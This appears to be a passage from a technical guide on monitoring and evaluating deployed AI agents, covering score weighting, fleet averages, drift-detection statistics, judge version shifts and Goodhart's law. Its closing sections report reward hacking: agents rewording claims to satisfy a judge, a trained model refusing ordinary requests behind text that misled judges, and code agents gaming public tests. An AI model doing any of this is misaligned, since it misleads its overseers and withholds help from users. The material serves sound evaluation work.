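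A team should check how much its conclusions depend on the weights. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) combines eight scores for a system that answers questions from company documents. Its weights run from 0.10 to 0.20, with the highest on avoiding invented statements. Equal weights, or extra weight on finding the right documents, typically changed the total by less than 3% and left the ranking on long questions the same. This is reassuring, but both alternatives were close to the original weights. Weights matter much more in the OECD's worked example, an index of technological achievement, where South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights and second with weights from pairwise comparisons of the indicators. The shop's ranking also reverses when the weight on policy passes 38%, which anyone choosing between the versions should know.

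The shop could fit the weights to later outcomes instead of relying on opinion, for example by using regression to find the weights that best predict whether a customer complains within 14 days. But customers rarely complain about refunds they weren't due, so the regression might give the policy score a weight near zero, or even a negative one.

Fitted weights can also reflect correlation rather than cause. Kohavi and Longbotham report that users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages are less likely to cancel, because heavy users see more errors and also tend to stay. A score fitted to cancellations could therefore reward errors. Also, 1,000 of version A's conversations contain only about ten policy breaches, far too few to estimate the effect of a breach. If two scorers overlap, the regression may give nearly all the weight to one this month and to the other next month.

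The choice of outcome needs as much care as the fitting. A search engine that gets worse can gain market share for a while, because people have to search more often to find an answer. The shop's equivalent might be messages per customer, which could rise because customers like the agent or because they have to repeat their questions. Repeat purchases over the next few months are probably a better outcome, though they take longer to measure and depend on much besides the agent.

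For a shop of this size, judgement is the better starting point. The shop can then check whether the combined score predicts later outcomes, and look for the reason if it doesn't. If the score includes repeated complaints, the shop has to remove them from the score before testing it against complaints, or it will partly be comparing complaints with themselves.

### Publishing the number

Reports should show the combined score alongside its component scores, any gate that failed and the number of missing scores. A reader who sees "94.75%, policy 93%, gate failed" is unlikely to choose version B by mistake. Reports should also include the weights and limits so that readers can question them.

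The figure also needs a margin of error. The shop should calculate it from each run's combined score, because failures that tend to occur together make the total less certain. With 1,000 scored runs of each version, the 95% margin on the difference between the two plain averages is about 1.0 points if the four kinds of failure are independent and about 1.7 points if they overlap as much as possible. B's lead of 1.25 points could therefore be due to chance, even before the shop allows for judge errors. The six-point difference in policy has a margin of about 1.7 points, so it is almost certainly real.

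When the shop changes a scorer, a weight or a limit, it should start a new series. Otherwise, if adding a fifth check lowers the pass-all rate from 84% to 80%, the chart will show a decline that has nothing to do with the agent. The shop can score the same few weeks of conversations under both definitions to see how much of the difference comes from the change. Since it keeps its traces, it may also be able to rescore older weeks, provided it uses the refund rules in force at the time. For trends over a year or more, hamel.dev suggests also tracking measures such as customer losses and active users, whose definitions can stay the same when the checks change.

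## Summarising a fleet and detecting a change in quality

The shop can now score each agent, and its managers also want one figure for the fleet. The obvious choice is the share of all conversations that pass. Suppose the judge scores every conversation correctly, and two successive weeks look like this.

| Agent | Week 1 conversations | Week 1 pass rate | Week 2 conversations | Week 2 pass rate |
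|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 1,000 | 70% | 3,000 | 72% |
| Orders | 3,000 | 85% | 3,000 | 86% |
| General questions | 6,000 | 95% | 4,000 | 96% |
| Fleet | 10,000 | 89.5% | 10,000 | 85.8% |

The fleet average fell by 3.7 points even though every agent improved, because refunds, the hardest requests, rose from 10% to 30% of traffic. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

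To see whether the agents changed, the shop can apply week 2's pass rates to week 1's mix of conversations:

0.1 × 72% + 0.3 × 86% + 0.6 × 96% = 90.6%

With the mix held fixed, quality rose by 1.1 points. Using week 2's mix for both weeks gives a rise of 1.3 points, from 84.5% to 85.8%. Either mix is reasonable, but the shop should choose one and keep it, because switching between them would change the figure.

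The plain average of 85.8% correctly describes what customers experienced. The agents failed 1,420 customers in week 2, up from 1,050 in week 1, which matters to whoever answers the complaints. The shop should report both averages, because the other one describes the agents.

A single agent's average can mislead in the same way if, say, furniture refunds become more common. The shop can also hold the mix of request types fixed, but it has to report a new type separately because that type has no share in the old mix.

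### Weighting by volume or by harm

An average over conversations gives the most weight to the busiest agent. If the refund agent's pass rate had dropped from 70% to 50% in week 1, the fleet average would have fallen by only two points.

*Who Drifted*, the paper that proposed anchor sets, simulated a drop in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when a strong judge scored 30% of the items. A monitor that tested each topic separately detected it in roughly 70% of runs with the same budget.

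The shop could instead weight failures by the harm they do. Suppose a failed refund conversation costs it $20 on average, a failed order conversation $8 and a wrong answer to a general question $1. Failures then cost $9,900 in week 1, and the refund agent causes 61% of that although it handles only a tenth of the conversations. In week 2 the cost roughly doubles to $20,320, but with week 1's mix of conversations it would have fallen to $9,200. The costs per failure are guesses, so the shop should test different ones, as it would with the weights in a combined score.

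### Agents with few runs

A company with 200 agents may have many that handle only a few tasks a week. If it ranks them all by pass rate, the agents with few tasks will tend to fill the top and bottom of the list, because a few lucky or unlucky runs can change their scores a lot.

A standard remedy, called shrinkage, pulls each agent's score towards the group average, and pulls hardest on agents with little data. Suppose the agents' true pass rates average 90%, with a standard deviation of four points between agents. A new agent has passed 14 of its 20 scored runs, or 70%. The weight on its own result is:

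weight = variance between agents / (variance between agents + sampling variance)

The variance between agents is 0.04², or 0.0016. The sampling variance is 0.9 × 0.1 / 20, or 0.0045. The weight on the agent's own pass rate is therefore 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.0045), or 0.26, and the estimate is 0.26 × 70% + 0.74 × 90%, or 84.8%. An agent that had passed 70% of 2,000 runs would have a weight of 0.97 and an estimate of 70.5%.

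The company can estimate the variance between agents by subtracting the variance expected by chance from the variance in their observed pass rates. It should shrink each agent's pass rate towards the average for similar agents, since a refund agent has little in common with one that books meeting rooms. The adjusted rate is only a best guess, so someone should still read the new agent's six failed runs, particularly if the agent handles money.

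### Agents with different criteria

The shop's questions agent scores 95% and its refund agent 70%, but these scores don't show which agent does its job better, because the two have different tasks and scorers, and the judge's errors may also differ between them. Microsoft's *Agent observability in Azure Monitor at Ignite 2026* (2026) warns that even scores on a common scale have to be read against their own scorers' criteria.

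One way around this is to define success separately for each type of task, then count successes. Microsoft's *Define multi-agent success metrics* includes code that looks up the criteria for the type of request, checks the final state of the system and returns yes or no. If nobody has defined criteria for a type, the code reports an error. The share of completed tasks is then a single number for all types, but its accuracy depends on the definitions. For one type, the conditions include a refund above zero and a printed label, and neither would catch a refund of the wrong amount.

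The alternative is to compare each agent with its own past and report how many are below their normal range. The company can then report that six of 200 agents have declined without deciding whether processing a refund is harder than booking a meeting room. It can also apply one measure to every agent, such as repeated complaints, as long as customers are equally likely to complain when any of the agents fails.

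### Failures that one agent passes to another

Suppose the questions agent tells a customer that the refund period is 60 days and hands the conversation to the refund agent, which correctly refuses the refund. The customer complains, and the complaint counts against the refund agent.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, and finds that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. In one of its illustrations, a single planning error causes four visible defects. If each defect lowered a different agent's score, the dashboard would show four problems instead of one.

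To find where a failure began, an engineer can correct the earliest suspicious step and run the later steps again. If the refund conversation goes well once the customer has the right information, the failure began with the questions agent. This test requires a trace that covers both agents, which is difficult when they run on different companies' platforms. In November 2026, Microsoft released a preview of a tool for following requests across platforms.

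Averaging the scores of separate agents can also overstate the fleet's quality. If a task passes through three agents that each do their part correctly 95% of the time, their average score is 95%. But if their errors are independent and any error spoils the result, only about 86% of tasks succeed. The fleet figure should therefore count each customer's task once, by its final result.

### What Microsoft's fleet view reports

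Microsoft's *Monitor agent health and performance across your fleet* describes a page that shows health scores, alerts, the number of active agents, error rates and compliance for all of a company's agents. Microsoft also lists run completion, cost trends and blocked behaviours among the main figures. A manager can click through to a single agent and then to its traces. The guide calls the health scores "trend-based" but doesn't give a formula, so it is unclear how much they depend on the quality of the agents' work.

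Run completion measures whether the software worked. Microsoft's *Monitor agents with the Agent Monitoring Dashboard* defines the run success rate as the percentage of runs that complete successfully, and recommends investigating if it drops below 95%. Scores from judges and other scorers appear separately and cover only a sample. The kettle refund would count as a successful run, since every tool responded and the agent finished its reply. A run could also count as failed because the agent crashed after sending a correct refund.

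Microsoft warns that a fleet can also break rules while meeting all its operational targets, if its agents use unapproved models or lack required protections.

Some features of the view affect how to read it:

- Two managers may see different totals, because each sees only the agents they have permission to see.
- Agents that aren't connected to Microsoft's logging service have no health metrics, so a gap in the data could be mistaken for a lack of problems.
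- The error rate in Microsoft's table of agents covers the last month. If an agent with steady traffic starts failing half its runs today, its monthly rate rises by less than two points by tomorrow.
- By default, each scoring rule runs at most 100 times an hour and skips the rest. Busy hours are then underrepresented unless the company weights the scores.

Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, lists the latest fleet view as a public preview, so these details may change.

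### How many runs it takes to see a fall

A simple way to detect a change is to compare two windows of time, such as this week and last week. The number of scored runs needed in each window is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates before and after the change. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size.

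| Fall in pass rate | Scored runs in each window |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 |
| 90% to 87% | 1,770 |
| 90% to 89% | 14,700 |

A 10% sample of week 1 would include only 100 refund conversations. Even if the refund agent had a pass rate of 90%, the shop would need about 18 weeks to fill one window and detect a three-point fall. If it scored every refund conversation, it could fill the window in under two weeks. If it knew the old rate almost exactly from a long, stable history, it would need about 840 new runs to detect the same fall.

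The table assumes a perfect judge. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, as in the earlier example, a true fall from 90% to 87% appears as a fall from 84% to 82.2%. Detecting this smaller fall takes about 6,800 runs in each window, so improving the judge may speed up detection more than enlarging the sample would.

The length of the window also affects how quickly a change shows up. If an agent's pass rate drops from 90% to 60% overnight, a 28-day average falls by only about one point after the first day. A one-day window shows the full drop but is much noisier. Comparing each week only with the one before misses slow declines, because a loss of half a point a week looks like noise but adds up to five points in ten weeks. The shop could use a short window to catch sudden failures and compare a longer one with a fixed baseline to catch slow declines.

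### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories have long used control charts to decide when a measurement has moved too far from normal. On its chart, the shop draws a line at its usual pass rate and limits three standard errors above and below it. With 1,000 scored runs a week and a usual rate of 90%, one standard error is 0.95 points, so the limits are 87.2% and 92.8%. If quality doesn't change, the weekly pass rate falls outside these limits by chance about once in 370 weeks.

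*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that fixed baselines may not suit agents that learn or whose inputs adapt to them. But if the shop updates its baseline regularly, it risks accepting a slow decline as normal. The shop would be safer changing the baseline only after somebody has reviewed the reason for the change.

Control charts look at one week at a time, so they are slow to detect small, lasting changes. A cumulative sum, a method that dates from 1954, adds the shortfalls together:

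new total = max(0, old total + usual rate − this week's rate − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary noise from accumulating. Suppose the shop sets it at 0.5 points and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 4. If the weekly rates are 89.0%, 88.4%, 88.9%, 88.3% and 88.6%, the running totals are 0.5, 1.6, 2.2, 3.4 and 4.3. The alarm comes in the fifth week, although no weekly rate fell below the control chart's lower limit.

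If the true rate falls to 88.5%, the cumulative sum takes about five weeks on average to raise an alarm and the control chart takes about eleven. The cumulative sum also produces slightly more false alarms, roughly one every ten years of stable quality compared with one every fourteen for the chart's lower limit.

### Tests that stay valid when checked continuously

The usual 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a test run once, on data collected for it. If a dashboard repeats the test after every new score, each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* repeated a standard test on a moving window, and the test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed, and on 67% in a second dataset.

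Other tests allow constant checking. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes tests based on e-values, which limit false alarms even if the person watching decides when to stop. These tests work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing is wrong.

Suppose the claim is that an agent still passes at least 90% of its runs. The balance starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 8/9, and each failure doubles it. If the true rate is exactly 90%, the balance stays the same on average, because 0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such a balance ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often anybody looks. If the true rate drops to 80%, the balance typically reaches 20 after about 70 runs.

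This simple version works poorly for monitoring because every good period shrinks the balance. After 500 runs at 90%, the balance would typically be so small that another 400 runs at 80% would only bring it back to 1. Methods called e-detectors address this by, in effect, starting new bets as they go. They limit how often false alarms occur on average, rather than the chance that one ever occurs.

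*Who Drifted* compared an e-value test with a type of cumulative sum for detecting a judge that had become slightly more lenient. Both kept false alarms below 10%. The e-value test detected the change in 97% of streams on one dataset and 83% on the other, while the cumulative sum detected it in 8% and 40%. The cumulative sum also needed separate streams of normal data to set its alarm level. This is one author's comparison on two datasets, so it doesn't show that cumulative sums are generally poor.

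*Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that companies already use e-values to control software releases and monitor experiments. The average of several e-values is itself a valid e-value, even when they are correlated, so they are easy to combine across a fleet whose agents share a model.

### Fifty false alarms a day

A company that tests 200 agents on five scores every day runs 1,000 tests. At the 5% significance level, about 50 of them will raise an alarm each day even if nothing has changed. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026), Microsoft has hundreds of thousands of internal agents. The same tests on 100,000 agents would give about 25,000 false alarms a day, and people would soon ignore all alarms.

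The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then has a level of 0.005%, and the company gets about one false alarm every 20 days. The correction also lowers sensitivity, so detecting a fall from 90% to 87% would take about 5,400 runs in each window instead of 1,770.

A milder remedy limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. For each test, the company computes a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed. It then sorts the 1,000 p-values from smallest to largest. To keep the expected share of false alarms to 10%, it finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/1,000 × 10%, and investigates the first k results. If that gives 30 alarms, it can expect about three to be false. This suits a daily list for engineers to work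 through. The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, combined this method with a minimum size of change to avoid reporting differences too small to matter. They studied three upgrades between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each model 900 questions 50 times. They also shuffled the labels of the old and new models to see how many changes their procedure would report when there were none. A company could similarly check its own alarms by running them on a month of old scores, shuffled.

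The company can also reduce the number of tests:

- It can test one combined score per agent each day and look at the five separate scores only after an alarm.
- It can require an alarm on two days running. If each day's data are separate, this cuts the 50 false alarms to about 2.5, but delays every real one by a day.
- It can group alarms from agents that share a model, a tool or a judge. Forty alarms in one morning probably have one cause.

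The company should investigate a serious failure, such as a leaked address, immediately, even if it happens only once.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

Before looking for a cause, the shop should check that no scores are missing, since a batch of scoring failures can look like a drop in quality. It can then compare four kinds of evidence.

| Cause | Tool logs | Pass rate within each request type | Judge's scores on the anchor set | New replies to a fixed set of requests |
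|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool outage | Errors or delays | Falls where the agent needs the tool | Same | Worse while the tool is down |
| Changed mix of requests | Normal | Same | Same | Same |
| Changed scorer | Normal | Shifts, often for several agents | Shifted | Score differently, but people see no change |
| Changed agent | Normal | Falls | Same | Worse |

Tool outages are the quickest to check. The shop compares runs that called the tool with runs that didn't, and checks whether the fall began when the errors did. A tool that returns wrong data without an error, like the policy tool in the kettle example, is harder to catch, so the shop should also compare some tool results with the original records.

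To check whether a change in the mix of requests caused the fall, the shop recalculates the average using last month's shares of each request type. If the fall disappears, the agent probably hasn't changed, though it may need better instructions for the requests that have become common. This check works only if the categories are narrow enough. If "refunds" includes both kettles and wardrobes, a shift from one to the other will still look like a decline in the agent's quality.

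A change in an agent is easiest to find if every run records the versions of the model, the instructions, the tools and the judge. The shop can then split the pass rate by version. This doesn't help if the model's supplier changes the model without renaming it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for such changes by querying 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months. Each query asked for a single token, and the researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible tokens. They compared each window of 24 queries with the one before and reported a change only when the difference was far above its usual level. They concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. For one provider, Fireworks, they found nine changes across 14 services, or about 2.2 per service per year. The checks cost about 14 cents a year per service. They show that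 a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse.

The shop can find that out by giving the current agent a fixed set of old requests in a test copy of its systems and scoring the new replies. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied how small such a set can be, using 574 past test runs of a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The most accurate method chose questions adaptively. With 200 questions, 38.5% of the full test, its score differed from the full result by about one point on average. But the team deployed fixed sets balanced by difficulty because they were simpler to operate.

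*RADE* (2026) proposes comparing two versions of an agent by the share of requests in a fixed set on which they choose different types of outcome. If the old and new refund agents choose differently between paying, refusing and calling a colleague on 14 of 200 requests, the share is 7%. Some of the 14 changes may be improvements, so the statistic is mainly useful for finding cases that engineers should read. It would also miss errors where the new agent still pays but sends the wrong amount.

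The shop should compare results request by request as well as overall. In Xu and Wu's study, for every combination of upgrade and test, the new model answered some questions reliably better and others reliably worse. One set of upgrades raised average scores by up to 7.3 points, yet answers to up to 8.3% of the questions got worse. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti (2026) similarly found that tests aimed at particular risks can reveal declines that don't show up in overall scores.

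### Separating a changed judge from a changed agent

The agent can't affect the old runs in the anchor set, so if the judge's scores on them shift by more than its normal noise, the judge or its instructions must have changed.

Suppose the refund agent's pass rate falls from 84% to 79%. The judge originally passed 168 of the shop's 200 anchors and now passes 158. Twelve runs have changed from pass to fail and two from fail to pass. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The judge has therefore almost certainly become stricter, by about five points, which would account for the whole fall. Scoring the same runs twice makes the test much more sensitive than comparing two separate samples of 200, where a five-point difference could easily be chance.

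*Who Drifted* rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth live item and ran one alarm on the anchors and another on the live scores. In one experiment, it replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. Most scores rose by two to seven points on a 100-point scale. The anchor alarm detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of about 500 live items. With 50 anchors and a check every 20 items, it did so in only four runs.

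In another experiment, the same judge received stricter instructions, which lowered most of its scores by 4 to 15 points and could also set off the live alarm. After a live alarm, the monitor waited up to 300 items to check whether the anchors would raise one too. It correctly identified a judge change in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed the change to the agent in the other ten. Checking the anchors too rarely risks more of these errors. In a related test with the smaller, slower anchor set, the monitor attributed 48 of 60 judge changes to the agent.

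In half of the 120 runs the agent had also become worse, but the monitor still reported only a judge change. This rule is sensible because a changed judge makes the live scores unreliable, but the agent may still have got worse. After a judge change, the shop should therefore label some new runs and test the agent again. It should also watch for rising anchor scores, because a more lenient judge can hide a real decline without setting off an alarm for falling scores.

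Anchors can also go out of date. After the shop cut its refund period to 30 days, some refunds that people had labelled correct would have been wrong under the new rule. The shop can store each anchor with the rules that applied at the time, or replace the outdated anchors and start a new baseline.

### How judges shift when their models change

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether newer judges are stricter, as teams often expect, by having old and new versions of several models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The table shows the average shift, in standard deviations, on 48 selected anchors and on a larger pool.

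| Old and new judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |
| DeepSeek Flash to Pro | 0.42 more lenient | Not measured |

The average conceals the worst problem, which is that the new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. It still wrote a specific rationale for each one, so a person who read a few of its verdicts might not have noticed. The same version did not do this when it reviewed code, so a judge that works for one task needs to be tested again for another.

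Newer judges aren't reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax models. According to Zhang and Yang's summary, only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next clearly improved accuracy.

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls before a team adopts a new version. The team scores a few dozen anchors several times, including some known to be good and some known to be bad, and then checks for these problems in order:

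1. If more than half of the scores have the same value, or the judge barely separates good anchors from bad ones, the team should not use the new judge.
2. If the judge ranks the anchors differently, by more than it would when scoring them twice with the same version, the team should rescore its old runs or keep the old judge.
3. If only the general level of the scores has moved, and more than 10% of the anchors cross the pass mark, the team can adjust the new scores to match the old scale.

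The researchers set these limits after seeing much of their data, so other teams should treat them as starting points. They then applied the limits unchanged to the GPT and DeepSeek judges. The old and new GPT judges disagreed about the pass mark on 12.5% of the anchors, so the test showed that the scores needed adjusting. On the larger pool they disagreed on 33%, and adjusting the scores reduced this to 19%. Because the anchors revealed the right problem but greatly understated its size, the shop should follow up any shift on its anchors by running both the old and new judges on a few hundred recent conversations.

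## Why optimising a score can raise it without raising quality

When an agent has got worse, the shop will change it, and will probably use the agent's scores to decide which change to keep. Goodhart's law applies here: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to 1996 and notes that work from 1969 and 1975 already contained many of the key ideas.

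Optimising a score often improves quality, at least for a while, so the law is too strong if taken literally. The shop needs to know how much of a gain in the score reflects better quality, and when further optimisation starts to do harm.

### Four ways a score changes an agent

- The shop can write several versions of an agent's instructions, score each one and keep the best.
- A program can write the versions too. It proposes new instructions, scores them, and starts the next round from the winner. It may try hundreds of versions overnight.
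- A developer can train the model on the scores. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each request, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can also use scores just to pick which past conversations go into the training data.
- An agent can revise its own work. A judge reads a draft reply and returns its objections, and the agent rewrites the draft until it passes.

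*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a full cycle in which automatic evaluation guides data collection, data selection, training and answer refinement. One faulty scorer can therefore affect a model at several points.

An agent that revises its own work can raise its score without improving the work, even without any training. Suppose the shop's judge flags the statement "the money will arrive within five days" because no tool result supports it. The agent can raise its score by looking up the payment time, which helps the customer. It can also raise its score by deleting the statement or rewording it so that the judge no longer flags it, but neither change helps the customer.

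*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024), an early study of this problem, describes an agent that writes social media posts to attract engagement. When the agent revised its earlier posts to make them more engaging, they also became more toxic. Tests on a fixed set of requests miss this because the harm builds up over repeated rounds.

### Choosing the best of 100 versions

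Choosing between versions is the simplest case to calculate. Each version's score has two parts:

score = quality + error

The error includes chance in which conversations the shop scored and any bias in the judge towards that version's style. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one unit. The shop scores 100 versions and keeps the one with the highest score.

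1. The variances add up to 2, so the standard deviation of the scores is √2, or 1.41 units.
2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5 units above average.
3. The part of this that is quality equals the variance of quality divided by the total variance, a formula that Gao and colleagues prove. Here it is one half, so the winner's expected quality is 1.8 units above average.

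The other half of the gain is scoring error. The winning version is probably good, but the scorer probably also overrated it, because being good and being overrated both help a version win.

Suppose the versions' true pass rates average 85% with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and the scoring errors also have a standard deviation of two points. The winner will score about 92%, but its true pass rate will be about 88.5%. Errors of this size are realistic, because chance alone produces them if the shop scores 320 conversations for each version, even with a perfect judge.

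| Versions tried | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality if the scorer made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The gains are disappointing, but quality still rises in every row, so errors like these can't explain why an agent would get worse as its score improves.

If luck inflated the winner's score, its score on new conversations will fall to about 88.5%. If the judge's scores are biased towards this version's writing style, the version will score 92% again, and the shop may take the second result as confirmation.

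### How quality can fall

For quality to fall, some errors must be cheap to increase, or must grow at quality's expense.

For an example of a cheap error, suppose one version in 50 happens to contain a phrase that raises the judge's score by ten units and does nothing for customers. A search over ten versions will probably not include the phrase, and the winner's quality averages 0.9 units. A search over 100 versions includes it 87% of the time. The phrase then decides the winner, and average quality drops to about 0.6. Trying ten times as many versions has produced a worse agent, even though the errors are still independent of quality. (With 1,000 versions, about 20 contain the phrase and the search picks the best-scoring of those, so quality recovers to 1.3. It would have been 2.3 without the phrase.)

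A program that rewrites instructions can do more damage than this, because it starts each round from the previous winner instead of drawing versions at random. If that winner contains the phrase, the next round may repeat or strengthen it.

Scoring errors that let the score rise while quality falls often appear when optimisation pushes an agent outside the range on which the scorer was checked. Suppose the shop checked its judge only on replies with no extra explanation or one extra paragraph, and found it exactly right. The judge gives three points for each extra paragraph. The first is worth three points to customers too, but they get little from the second and dislike any beyond that.

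| Extra paragraphs | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 |

A mild search improves the replies, but a strong one quadruples the score the judge gave to one extra paragraph and removes the entire improvement.

Gao and colleagues call this "extremal" Goodhart, using a classification that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. "Regressional" Goodhart is the ordinary noise in the previous calculation. "Causal" Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't produce it. For example, well-informed answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it better informed. In "adversarial" Goodhart, the agent manipulates the scorer.

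A higher score can also come from an easier test, as Jarmak points out. If the shop scores only the conversations that the agent finishes alone, the agent will raise its pass rate by handing every difficult customer to a human colleague.

### The rise and fall in a controlled experiment

Gao and colleagues were the first to carefully measure over-optimisation, which means improving a proxy past the point where true quality stops improving. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used labels from a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as the proxies.

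They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. They generated *n* answers to each request and kept the one with the highest proxy score, and they also used reinforcement learning. In both cases the proxy score rose while the gold score first rose and then fell. For the best of *n* answers, the gain in the gold score followed this formula:

gain = d(α − βd)

The distance d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which for the best of *n* answers is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The gain in quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

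If α is 2 and β is 0.5, which are invented values, the gain peaks at 2 with about 150 answers and falls to 1.5 with 22,000. The real constants depended on the proxy. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is good evidence that they hadn't just fitted noise.

Larger proxies and more labels gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance from the original model.

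*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4's preferences, rose and fell in a similar way under training methods that have no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent this. Removing the explicit scorer therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because the preferences used in training are still a proxy for quality.

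Both studies measured quality with a model, so they don't account for the ways human labels fail to reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

### Training against judges that reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with language-model judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is safer to train against than one that scores immediately. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b. The researchers trained smaller judges to copy its 0-to-9 scores, then used each smaller judge to train three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

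The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with the gold judge before anybody trained a model against them. The measure corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement beforehand | Gold judge's scores as training went on |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with written criteria for each request | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
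| 8 billion, reasoning, without copying the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning, after copying the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning, after copying the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

By the end of training, the judges used in it gave nearly all the models near-maximum scores, so those scores alone couldn't distinguish the good runs from the bad ones. A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training didn't predict the outcome either. The judge in the fourth row agreed less with the gold judge than the one in the first row, and much less than the one in the second, but training with it led to far higher gold scores. A calibration set measures how accurate a judge is on the answers an agent gives now, and optimisation changes those answers. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the fall, and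 a penalty for moving away from the original model did not prevent it.

The answers behind the last two rows are worse than their scores suggest. The researchers inspected about 100 answers from one model, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had learned to consistently refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that misled the judge into approving it. The text also misled the gold judge, and rewriting that judge's instructions several times to counter the trick made no difference.

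The trick also worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. The model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on difficult technical requests, and the other two trained models did not match it. The trick therefore doesn't always work, and stronger judges may resist it. But a small model found it by trial and error, and it got undeserved high scores from two much more capable judges that had different roles in the experiment. When a team confirms its gains with a second judge, the two judges may share a weakness.

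### Code agents and held-back tasks

The same gap appears when the scorer is a program. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, presented at ICLR 2026, studied agents that repeatedly rewrite code and measure the result. Some agents tried to speed up programs for graphics chips, and others worked on general algorithms. The agents could see their scores on a public set of tests, but the researchers withheld other tests to measure real improvement. The study covered thousands of runs with three frontier models.

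In 73.8% of chip-program optimisations and 46.8% of algorithm optimisations, the public score improved but the held-back score did not. The share of such cases rose with the length of the search, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

These figures count every optimisation in which only the public score improved. That would include code that merely happened to suit the public tests, so the figures don't mean that the agents cheated in most runs. For a team deciding whether to release a new version, the cause matters less than the fact that the public score often rose without a real improvement.

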